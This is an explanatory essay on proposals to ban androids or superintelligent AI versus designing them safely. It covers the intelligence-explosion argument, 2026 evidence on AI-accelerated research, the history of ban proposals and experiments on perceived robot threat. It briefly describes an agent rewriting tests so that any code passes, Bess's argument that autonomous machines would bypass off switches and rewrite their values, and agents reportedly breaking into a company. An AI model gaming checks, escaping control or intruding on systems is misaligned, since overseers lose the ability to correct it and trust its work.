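# Banning androids and superintelligent machines, or designing them to live with people

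## Androids, the singularity and the two responses

The prospect that machines may escape human control has led to two opposed proposals, which are to ban building such machines or to design them to live and work safely with people. Supporters of a ban argue that the danger is too great, and the known means of control too weak, for anyone to go ahead. Supporters of design often accept the danger, but argue that a ban would restrain only the developers who obey it and leave the technology to others who take fewer precautions. For decades mostly mathematicians and novelists debated the question, but it has since reached politics. In September 2026, members of the British and American legislatures introduced bills against superintelligence.

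### The machines in question

An android is a robot designed to look and behave like a human being. The Japanese engineer Hiroshi Ishiguro built one, the Geminoid, as a copy of himself with silicone skin. "Humanoid robot" is a wider term for any robot with a roughly human shape. Honda's ASIMO had two arms and walked on two legs, but its white plastic shell and dark visor made it look clearly like a machine.

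An artificial agent is a machine or program that pursues goals by choosing its own actions, and it doesn't need a body. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 30,000 purely software agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. They did research and engineering.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. A chess engine does not qualify, because it beats every human player but can do nothing else. No developer has yet shown a system that would qualify, such as one that outdid the best people at physics, law, strategy and persuasion.

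Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. If a programmer asks an agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests so that anything passes, it has done what was asked but defeated the purpose of the instruction. This is a nuisance in a small program, but the worry about superintelligence is largely that the same kind of mismatch could occur in a system nobody can correct.

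### Good's chain and Vinge's deadline

The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer predict or steer events. In 1951, Alan Turing already expected that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and at some stage take control, according to a timeline of such ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). The British statistician Irving John Good later described one way this might happen quickly.

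Good (1962) reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a human baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton or better for a little more money. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected an explosive development in science at that stage.

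Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its standard form. It goes roughly like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
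4. Those machines could in turn design better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He did not ask for a ban, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

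Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) took up Good's chain and focused on its condition. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, presented the essay at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

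Vinge argued by analogy that the change would be fast. Natural selection solves problems slowly, by letting animals live or die. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run through the possibilities in their heads. A machine that ran the same kind of simulation much faster still would be to people what people are to other animals. Vinge therefore thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence of his own idea, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. The "end of the human era" need not mean extinction, though Vinge counted extinction among the possibilities and doubted that it was the most frightening one.

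He also listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. A ban on intelligent machines would leave at least the biological route open.

### What the argument assumes, and the evidence of 2026

Good's argument depends on three premises: machines will match human skill at designing machines, each gain will make the next one easier, and nothing else will slow the process down.

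The premise about each gain matters more than it may seem. Suppose the first redesign takes two years and every later one takes half as long as the one before. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds four years. In general, if the first step takes time *t* and each later step takes *r* times as long as the one before, with *r* below one, the total never exceeds *t*/(1 − *r*). Suppose instead that the easy improvements come first and each redesign takes 1.5 times as long as the last, so that the first takes two years, the second three, and the third four and a half. The machines still improve themselves, but progress slows down. Self-improvement therefore produces an explosion only if the machines get better at the work faster than the remaining problems get harder.

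Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from one company, Anthropic, and is strongest on the premise about skill. *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model receives code that trains a small AI system and must make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Claude Opus 4 averaged about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. In another experiment, agents worked on the open question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers had recovered about 23% in a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale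 models. Anthropic also reports that large gaps remain where Claude has to choose goals.

The company's best-known figure is that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint adds that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic produced the figures itself, drawing about 15,000 tasks from internal records and having a Claude model grade how far AI had automated them, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

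The best evidence on whether gains compound is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and its staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. They estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI and were confident that a faster build-up of training compute had not caused it (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

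The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Other reasonable choices of method gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR* (2026). Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details might give others "a road map" for going faster, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Even the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reads METR's findings as grim confirmation, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, written as thezvi, that someone who looked only at publicly released models could see one step up with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

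A doubling within a year could be the early stage of a compounding process, or it could come from a single large boost that coding agents gave to research and that will level off. One year of data is hardly enough to distinguish between the two.

Staff impressions do not help much. The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, while the models improved only about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that a lot of extra output produces little extra progress, or that people overrate their own speed. METR (2026), which reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, had already found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because people seldom give well-calibrated answers to such questions. *RSI Is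 the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, who detected "some marketing" in Anthropic's account of its own progress, along with much sincere belief.

The remaining premise is that nothing slows the chain. METR saw no significant bottleneck ahead. Anthropic concedes that progress could level off for lack of chips, electricity or some missing idea, though it thinks this unlikely. For now, the scarce resource seems to be people. Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become a constraint too. This limit is awkward to rely on because a company that wants to go faster can loosen it by supervising less, and anyone worried about control would want to keep that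 supervision.

So the 2026 evidence makes the first link in Good's chain look much less speculative than it did, weakly supports the second, and leaves the third open. It doesn't show that the machines at the end of the chain would escape control, which is a further claim that depends on alignment.

### Humanlike bodies and superhuman capability

A ban could forbid machines with humanlike bodies or machines with superhuman capability. People often conflate the two, but a machine can have either property without the other.

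Ishiguro's Geminoid has a body about as humanlike as its makers could manage. A person in another room operates it and speaks through it, so the intelligence visitors encounter is human. The Geminoid would be illegal under a ban on androids but not under a ban on superintelligence.

Claude Mythos Preview is the reverse case. It has no face or limbs, yet Anthropic says that within weeks it had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in some of the world's most important software. It is not a superintelligence, but a superintelligence could also exist as a program on servers, and a law against androids would not cover it. Good wrote that people would probably build their machine in their own image, but he presumably meant that it would resemble the brain, since he expected it to consist of vast artificial neural circuitry.

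The two bans also answer different worries. A humanlike body may lead people to mistake a machine for a person or grow attached to it, even if the machine is not very intelligent. Superhuman capability raises the question of who is in control, whatever the machine looks like. Compliance with a ban on androids would also be easier to check, because an inspector can see whether a robot has a human face. To find out whether a program exceeds human ability in nearly all fields, someone has to devise a test, and ideally run it before the program exists. A superintelligent program that operated an android would fall under both bans. Fiction has favoured this case, which may be why the two are so easy to confuse.

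### From prohibition to cooperative design

The responses vary in strictness. A permanent prohibition outlaws a class of machine and sets no conditions for lifting the ban. The computer scientist Bill Joy's "relinquishment" goes further and gives up the research itself. Milder proposals specify what would end the ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable.

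A moratorium, or pause, is a halt intended to be temporary, usually to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Some developers want at least the option to pause, which is much less than actually pausing. In a June 2026 post quoted by Scientific American, Anthropic wrote that the world would be better off with the option to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced AI.

Under licensing, a developer may build a powerful system once a regulator has examined the plans or the tests and given permission, much as governments treat new medicines and nuclear power stations. Licensing forbids nothing outright, but its strictness depends on the conditions, and conditions that nobody can meet amount to a ban.

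Cooperative design puts most of the effort into the machines and the rules around them. Muehlhauser traces the demand for human-friendly goals in superintelligent machines back to Good in 1959, which makes it as old as the idea of an intelligence explosion. Vinge favoured a version in which people stay part of the system. He proposed human-computer teams at chess tournaments and decision aids that take guidance from their users as well as giving it, because he thought improving people might be easier than building a mind from scratch.

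These positions can be combined. A moratorium can give alignment research more time, and a licence can require a cooperative design. Someone may also want to permit androids under rules of conduct and forbid superintelligence, or the other way round.

Vinge would have doubted most of these proposals. He argued that automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a law against it merely ensures "someone else will get them first". Supporters of cooperative design like this argument, but he applied it to safe design too. He thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would then favour the more dangerous model. If he was right about competition, a ban needs some way to bind rivals, and so does a safe design unless it puts its builders at very little disadvantage.

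## How fear of machine takeover became a demand for a ban

The demand to outlaw or destroy machines before they overtake people is older than the computer. The English writer Samuel Butler made it in a newspaper article in 1863 and again in a novel nine years later, though he may have been joking. More than 150 years passed before anyone put it to a legislature as a bill. The writers who took up the demand in the meantime broadly shared the fear but disagreed widely about what to forbid and who should forbid it.

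### The machine-breakers of Erewhon

In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller gets into trouble in a remote country for owning a watch. He learns that the Erewhonians were once far ahead of Europe in engineering. Then a professor wrote a book arguing that machines were destined to supplant people, and the country fought a civil war that reduced its population by half. The anti-machinists won, destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years and outlawed new ones. They chose that cutoff after years of argument over whether to spare a type of mangle used by washerwomen, which they eventually judged dangerous.

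The professor's case rests on the speed of progress. The legal scholar James Boyle (2025) quotes the central passage in *Artificial Intelligence*. The professor argues that machines could still become more conscious even though they have little consciousness now, since a mollusc has little too. Machines had advanced enormously in a few hundred years while animals and plants had barely changed, and the world might last another twenty million years. He concludes that it would be safer to "forbid them further progress". His argument doesn't require any existing machine to be dangerous. The most complex machines of Butler's day were steam engines, industrial looms and mechanical calculators.

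*What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012) reprints an 1863 passage in which Butler reasoned that machines could not kill and eat people as people do sheep, because they would need human help to reproduce, feed and recover from breakdowns. On this view, people would survive as something like livestock or servants. Butler still ended the article, "Darwin among the Machines", by calling for war to the death against machines and the destruction of every one.

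Butler probably wrote the first full argument for a ban without wanting anyone to enact one, though readers still disagree about whether he meant any of it. According to Boyle, some think he was attacking the theory of evolution by showing that the same reasoning would lead to conscious machines. Others think he was parodying the theory's opponents, who wanted to suppress it and if necessary forbid its teaching. In the preface to the second edition, Butler denied that he had meant to ridicule Darwin. That counts against the first reading, although a satirist's account of his own satire is weak evidence. The Erewhonians also imprison people for being ill, which is a reason to hesitate before taking their laws as recommendations.

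Later writers took the idea at face value. Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) is set in a distant future where people have abolished thinking machines in a "Butlerian Jihad". Boyle suspects the name would have amused Butler.

### Asimov's diagnosis

Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories around 1940, thought the fear itself was the problem. He called it the Frankenstein complex, the expectation that an artificial being will turn on its maker. In *I, Robot* (1950), this fear has political consequences. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin recalls that opposition began when robots became more human. Trade unions objected to the competition for jobs, some religious groups objected too, and most governments eventually banned robots on Earth except for scientific research.

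Asimov's answer was to build the safeguard into the machine. Under his Three Laws, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey orders unless they conflict with that rule, and must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the first two laws. He was therefore an early supporter of cooperative design, and he treated a ban as the symptom of a phobia. In his fictional ban, though, robots are prohibited partly because they resemble people.

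### Relinquishment, war and the destruction of processors

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, was the first well-known technologist to seriously ask for something like a ban. He published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000. He feared genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Nuclear weapons had required scarce materials and enormous facilities, so only governments could build them. Joy thought the new technologies would let small groups cause comparable destruction. He also expected computers to become more intelligent than people, and worried that a rich elite in charge of the machines might decide what happened to everyone else.

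Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research altogether. Yampolskiy quotes Joy as saying that enforcement would need a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale". Joy also wanted scientists to adopt something like a Hippocratic oath and refuse dangerous work.

The essay became notorious partly because it took up a short argument from the 1995 manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who spent years attacking American researchers with bombs. Kaczynski argued that if computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people, and people let those machines make all their own decisions, nobody can guess how the machines will behave, and humanity is at their mercy. Joy condemned the bombings but thought the argument deserved an answer. Its origin is awkward for a policy proposal,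 though the argument can be sound or unsound whatever Kaczynski did.

Joy's critics mostly attacked his proposed remedy. The inventor Ray Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell cancer patients that their treatments were cancelled. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid accused Joy of tunnel vision for projecting the technologies forward while ignoring the social forces that shape them. Joy wanted limits on parts of three sciences, each with many peaceful uses. Later advocates of a ban have asked for much less.

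In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", his word for machines of godlike intelligence. He called those who wanted to build them Cosmists and those who wanted to stop them Terrans. Yampolskiy reports that de Garis expected the dispute to lead to a war this century that would kill billions, and that he called this war "almost inevitable". Yampolskiy stresses that de Garis was not advocating the war.

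"Almost inevitable" seems hard to justify. The forecast assumes that each camp would rather fight than lose, and that the camps would be clearly separate. So far they are not, as Anthropic builds some of the most capable models and has also said it wants the option of a halt. But de Garis did notice that some people might want machines to succeed humanity and would regard a ban as a crime against the future, a possibility Joy's essay played down. Yampolskiy reports that some scientists do see machines as the next step in evolution and think people have no right to stand in the way.

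Anthony Berglas proposed a more concrete law. He wanted governments to ban the production of more powerful processors, so that no self-improving program could get the computing power it needed. The main difficulty, as he acknowledged, was that existing computers might already be powerful enough, particularly if someone combined them into supercomputers or botnets (networks of hijacked machines). So ideally, he wrote, people would also destroy existing processors, which was a serious proposal to do what the Erewhonian programme had described.

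Yampolskiy thought the proposal useful mainly for its shock value. He doubted that anyone could easily enforce such laws unless society adopted an Amish-like way of life. He may have underrated the advantage of restricting chips, which inspectors can count, when nobody can inspect a program for superintelligence with any confidence. A ban on chips also avoids the need to define superintelligence. The compute threshold, a legal limit on the number of operations used to train a system, is a milder version of the same idea.

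Yampolskiy also describes the computer scientist Ben Goertzel's proposal to enforce a ban with an AI system called the "Singularity Steward". It would monitor the whole world and prevent anyone from developing dangerous technology, including superintelligence. But a system able to police every laboratory on Earth would itself need to be extremely capable, and people would need to be sure they could control it, which is the problem the ban was meant to avoid.

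### An android that redesigns itself

The text closest to a case against androids is *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, an appendix to a book by the historian Michael Bess. Bess imagines that scientists have built the first robot with a human form and human-level intelligence, and have given it humanlike motives. It therefore soon looks for ways to improve itself, much as a person might take up exercise or go back to university. It finds several dozen possible upgrades and makes them, which leaves it more intelligent, and then it looks again and finds more.

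In Bess's story, the robot's third round of rebuilding itself takes about half as long as the first. If the rounds kept shortening at the same rate, each would take about 0.71 times as long as the one before, and an endless series of them would be over in roughly 3.4 times the length of the first. Within weeks, nobody can recognise the robot, and it is rebuilding itself every few hours. The story assumes that each gain makes the next one easier, but the evidence for this is still weak.

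Bess's main argument doesn't depend on that speed. It concerns a dilemma about control, and can be put as follows:

1. A machine either has genuine autonomy or it doesn't.
2. If it doesn't, people can control it, but its abilities and its usefulness remain limited.
3. If it does, it will eventually find ways around whatever controls its makers install. It will bypass the off switch, revise its moral code and reinterpret the Three Laws to suit itself.
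4. So people cannot have a machine that is both fully autonomous and reliably under control.
5. Nobody can know how such a machine will treat people until it exists, and by then it may be too late to correct a mistake.

He concludes that people should defer such machines indefinitely, until they are "completely certain" that the machines would do no harm.

The third step is the doubtful one. Bess treats intelligence as skill at getting one's way, and infers that an intelligent machine would rewrite its own values. But skill at achieving goals gives a machine no obvious reason to replace them. Steve Omohundro, whose work Yampolskiy summarises, used economic theory to argue that intelligent machines will try to preserve their goals. If he is right, a machine that really cared about people would try to keep caring about them. A machine with badly chosen goals would protect them just as firmly,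 so Bess's conclusion may be right even if his argument fails. The difficulty would then be getting the goals right the first time, which designers can perhaps do.

Taken literally, Bess's condition for lifting the deferral can never be met, because no engineer is ever completely certain that a new machine will do no harm. The deferral therefore amounts to a permanent ban, although he does not say which body should impose it or how.

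### From an open letter to the Senate

For most of this history the machines did not exist, so a ban would not have interrupted anyone's work. In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for existing work to stop. "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The signatories were worried about propaganda, job losses and nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace people. They included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The leading developers did not pause, and within a few years they had far surpassed GPT-4.

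The same institute's much shorter Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", not to be lifted before there is both scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

The 2025 statement goes further than the 2023 letter in that its ban has no expiry date, but it requires less of companies. The letter would have interrupted work that laboratories were already doing or planning, whereas a company could support the statement and carry on as before, as long as it claimed that its current projects would not lead to superintelligence. The statement also does not specify who would enforce the ban or decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

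That vagueness probably helped it attract such an odd mix of people, who seem unlikely to agree on the text of a law. Hundreds of public figures had signed when the news broke. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, along with Wozniak, the businessman Richard Branson, the musician will.i.am, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

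Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has done more than any other US politician to turn the demand into a law. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, an opinion piece for *The Guardian*, he wrote of a "very real fear" that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. This was one of many worries he raised in the piece, including ones about the economy, war and the raising of children.

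By August 2026 Sanders was making demands of the companies directly. "Stop building machines that humans cannot control," he wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face (Axios, *Sanders calls for AI development pause*, 2026). He reminded them that each company had promised to stop or pause if its systems became too risky to control, and warned that the Senate would act if they did not. On September 23 he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced their bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development.

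Sanders made the broader case in "Don't Let Big Tech Dictate Humanity's Future", an article in *The Atlantic* dated October 16, 2026 on the *Press Releases* page of the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. A Spanish translation, Desde Abajo's *No dejemos que las grandes tecnologías dicten el camino de la humanidad* (2026), opens with the question of whether humans should keep controlling their planet or give way to another dominant species. Sanders argues that some of the richest people in tech have given alarming answers.

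Sanders first cites Altman, who wrote in 2017 that humans would be the first species to design their own descendants. Altman thought people would either create digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or find a way to merge with it, which he considered probably the best outcome. Sanders then cites Musk, who had recently posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a fine achievement for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and is then no longer needed. Peter Thiel, the co-founder of Palantir, hesitated at length when an interviewer asked whether he wanted the human race to endure, before conceding that it should.

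Sanders traces these attitudes to transhumanism, the belief that people can use technology to exceed human limits, by merging with machines or by creating a successor species. He sees the same project in Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, and in Argentine President Javier Milei's call, described by the Ukrainian outlet inshe.tv, for "non-human corporations" run by AI agents. Such companies would not need human shareholders, according to РБК-Україна's *ШІ може загрожувати людству*. On the other side, Sanders cites opinion polls and Pope Leo XIV, who insists in his first encyclical, published in May, that nothing should ever replace or surpass humanity.

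The quotations are weaker evidence than Sanders suggests. Altman was making a prediction, and Thiel did eventually favor human survival. Sanders also quotes Amodei, who said only that nobody knows whether AI models are conscious and that his company is open to the possibility. A person can take that view and still want humans to stay in charge. The quotations do show that several people with great power over AI regard the replacement of humanity as an open question.

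Joy and Bess feared that people would lose control of machines by accident. Sanders changes the argument for a ban by adding the fear that some people would hand over control on purpose, which makes his opponents look rather like de Garis's Cosmists. Better engineering could in principle prevent an accident, but it would not prevent a deliberate handover, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence would still carry out its owner's wishes. Part of Sanders's objection is that a handful of billionaires should not make this choice for everyone, which would still apply if alignment were solved.

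Sanders demands an immediate pause in the development of advanced systems and a ban on superintelligence until a federal body guarantees its safety. He replaces the scientific consensus required by the 2025 statement with the judgement of an agency, and he drops the separate requirement of public support, perhaps because he expects an elected Congress to supply it. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he told the Senate on December 2 that AI threatened "the very future existence of the human race", and that he plans to reintroduce the legislation in the Congress that begins in January.

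### Androids or capability

None of these writers singled out machines that look human for a ban, although people sometimes say that fear of the singularity makes its believers want androids outlawed. The Erewhonians smashed engines and a laundry mangle. The commandment that survives the jihad in *Dune* forbids machines in the likeness of a human mind and doesn't mention the body. Joy wanted to restrict fields of research, Berglas wanted to restrict processors, and the signatories of 2023 and 2025 wanted to restrict the training or development of very capable systems. An android of modest intelligence would be legal under both the 2023 and 2025 proposals.

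Bess comes closest to an exception, since his story opens with an android. But the android rebuilds its body until it looks quite different, and it becomes more dangerous as it becomes less human. His other example is the roboticist Hans Moravec's "bush robot", whose limbs branch repeatedly into ever finer fingers. Bess worries that such machines, because they would be so unlike people, might not share human ethical standards. The android's important feature is its humanlike motive to better itself, which a program on a server could also have.

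A humanlike body can even count as a safety measure. Yampolskiy mentions a work of fiction in which David Brin proposed giving intelligent machines humanoid bodies and raising them as children, so that they would absorb human values from society. The philosopher David Chalmers, by contrast, suggested confining the first AI systems to simulated worlds, which he thought safer than giving them physical bodies. But his concern was what a machine with any body, humanlike or not, could do in the real world.

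Sanders's campaign does mention robots, but he objects to the jobs they would do. In The Nation (2026) he asked whether leaders would be more willing to go to war if robot soldiers replaced human ones. Common Dreams' *'Humans First'* reports that in October, when Musk expressed concern about cruelty to AI systems that believe they feel pain, Sanders replied that Musk wanted to build millions of robots a year to replace workers, and ended with "HUMANS FIRST". The same complaint would apply to a warehouse robot on wheels. Some of the confusion may nevertheless arise because Sanders talks about replacement both for robots taking people's jobs and for a superintelligence taking over the planet, and a reader could easily picture one android doing both.

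An opinion piece on Common Dreams argues that the force of Sanders's greatest fear depends on what people imagine when they think of a mind superior to their own, and it lists familiar examples from films. Most of these are not androids. HAL 9000 is a spaceship's computer, Colossus is a defence computer, and Skynet is a network, although it sends out androids to kill. Of the individual characters listed, only Ava, from *Ex Machina*, has a humanlike body.

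The texts support half of the causal claim. Fear that machines will outgrow human control has repeatedly led people to demand bans, but on capabilities or the means of achieving them. Androids serve at most as illustrations. The partial exception is Asimov's fictional public, which grew more hostile as robots became more human, though he presented that hostility as prejudice. Texts by advocates cannot establish what ordinary supporters of a ban have in mind, and someone might well sign a statement about superintelligence while thinking of the Terminator. Some objections to androids, such as the complaint that they deceive people, have nothing to do with the singularity.

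No legislature appears to have banned androids as such. Governments that have dealt with robots in daily life have preferred rules of conduct. Yampolskiy cites a Robot Ethics Charter that South Korea adopted in 2007 and Japanese policies on how robots in homes should behave and how people should treat them. No government has enacted a ban on superintelligence either, but bills to ban it are pending, while none are pending for androids.

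## Experiments and surveys on why people want such machines banned

Campaigners' writings show what campaigners fear, but their supporters may have other reasons for wanting a ban. Psychologists have studied those reasons by showing different robots to randomly chosen groups of people and comparing their reactions. Random choice makes the groups roughly alike in other ways, so if one group feels more threatened, the robot is probably the cause. Pollsters put the same question to a sample of the whole population, which shows how common a view is but usually not why people hold it.

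Experimenters have mostly measured how threatened people feel and whether they would support robotics research, while pollsters have asked directly about bans.

### Threats to safety and threats to identity

Psychologists who study hostility between human groups distinguish two kinds of threat, and several of them have applied the distinction to robots. A realistic threat is one to a group's jobs, resources or physical safety. A warehouse worker may fear that a robot will take her job, for example, or someone may expect robots to attack people. An identity threat endangers the group's sense that it is distinct and special. People may feel this threat when they meet a robot that could pass for human, even if it is harmless and takes nobody's job.

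If people mainly feel an identity threat, a law could require androids to look artificial or carry a mark instead of banning them. But in the American experiment described next, people who felt one of the two threats strongly tended to feel the other as well (the correlation was 0.65).

### An android that outperforms people

*The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues, 2016) tested how a robot's body and abilities combine to make it threatening. The final sample was 311 Americans recruited online, who each watched one of four videos made to look like a short documentary. Every video showed real footage of robots cleaning, driving and looking after old people, followed by a one-minute interview with a robot. Some viewers saw an interview with the Geminoid, an android by Ishiguro, who co-wrote the paper. Others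 saw one with NAO, a humanoid robot that nobody would mistake for a person. Both robots had the same voice.

The researchers also varied what the robot and the narrator claimed. In half of the videos they claimed that the new generation of robots could outperform people at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. In the other half they claimed only that robots could do these things. Participants then rated five statements about each kind of threat on a scale from 1 to 7, and their support for robotics research, including a US government programme, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average answers were:

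| Video | Threat to jobs, safety and resources | Threat to human identity | Support for robotics research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, robots outperform people | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Android, no comparison with people | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| Humanoid, robots outperform people | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| Humanoid, no comparison with people | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

When the video also claimed that robots outperform people, people found the android more threatening than the humanoid, by about 0.5 standard deviations for jobs and safety and about 0.6 for identity. Psychologists would usually call these differences medium-sized. Without that claim, people found the two robots about equally threatening.

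The researchers had expected superior ability to matter on its own, but people who saw NAO felt no more threatened when they heard that robots outperform humans. This counts against the assumption that superhuman ability is what worries the public, though the test was weak because the video mentioned sports, chess and puzzles, and people have lived with unbeatable chess computers for years.

Support for research followed the same pattern less clearly. The android lowered support when the video included the claim of superiority, a borderline significant result (p = 0.05). Without the claim, the android seems to have raised support slightly, but this result was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The interaction, meaning the extra effect of combining the android with the claim, accounted for about 2% of the variation in each of the three measures, so most of the differences between people's answers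 had other causes.

The results also call for caution because only one robot represented each body type, and the Geminoid and NAO may differ in friendliness as well as in human likeness. In a pilot study with 85 people, the Geminoid scored 5.10 out of 7 for human likeness and NAO 4.05, a smaller contrast than photographs suggest. No one asked participants about a ban, and even the least supportive group was lukewarm rather than hostile, averaging 5.12 on a ten-point scale.

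Yogeeswaran and colleagues offer several explanations. Films may have taught people to expect androids to fight humans. People may also assume that a robot that looks like a machine is under human control. And when an android outperforms people, they can no longer set themselves apart from it by looks or ability, so they have to rethink what it means to be human.

*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on trust and the "uncanny valley", describes a more recent experiment with a similar result. The uncanny valley is the hypothesis that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until a near-perfect copy repels them. In the experiment, 369 people watched videos of café robots that looked mechanical, humanoid or fully human, and that either did limited tasks under supervision or worked with full autonomy. People were least willing to use the fully human-looking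 androids, especially the autonomous ones, and a sense of threat to human identity helped to explain their reluctance. The participants came from a single region and saw the robots only on video, and being unwilling to use an android does not necessarily mean wanting it banned.

### Robots that can disobey

A robot's autonomy can alarm people even when its body stays the same. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They presented the robots to some viewers as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands. Viewers in the first group rated robots in general as a greater threat, both to jobs, resources and safety and to human identity and uniqueness. They also had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of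 threat helped explain this opposition, but threats to jobs, resources and safety often explained more of it.

This is closer to what Bess and Sanders worry about than an android playing tennis is. But the experiment combined autonomy with disobedience, so it doesn't show whether people object to machines that act by themselves or only to machines that may refuse an order. A delivery robot, for example, can choose its own route and still stop whenever someone tells it to. If people object only to refusal, a machine that reliably deferred to them might meet much less resistance.

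Stapels and Eyssel (2021) point out in *Robocalypse?* that people sometimes hold strongly positive and strongly negative views of robots at the same time, and find the conflict unpleasant. A single scale from "oppose" to "favour" may put these people in the middle, next to people who don't care either way.

### Blurring the line between human and machine

Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, focused on appearance. They argued that people want the groups they belong to, including humanity, to be clearly distinct from others. An android would then be a kind of impostor. Earlier research had found that groups react harshly to impostors, such as a straight person who claims to be gay, because impostors blur a boundary that matters to the members.

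In the first of two Italian studies, 182 people each saw photographs of one robot, which was either an android, a two-legged humanoid, or a mechanical robot with wheels, four legs or a snakelike body. They then rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that the robot seemed to lessen the value of human existence, that it could damage relations between people, that someone could easily use it for evil, and that it would soon control humans. Average agreement was 2.19 for mechanical robots, 2.62 for humanoids and 3.23 for androids. The gap between androids and mechanical robots was about three-quarters of a standard deviation. A rating of 4 meant "neither agree nor disagree", so even people who saw an android disagreed with the statements on average.

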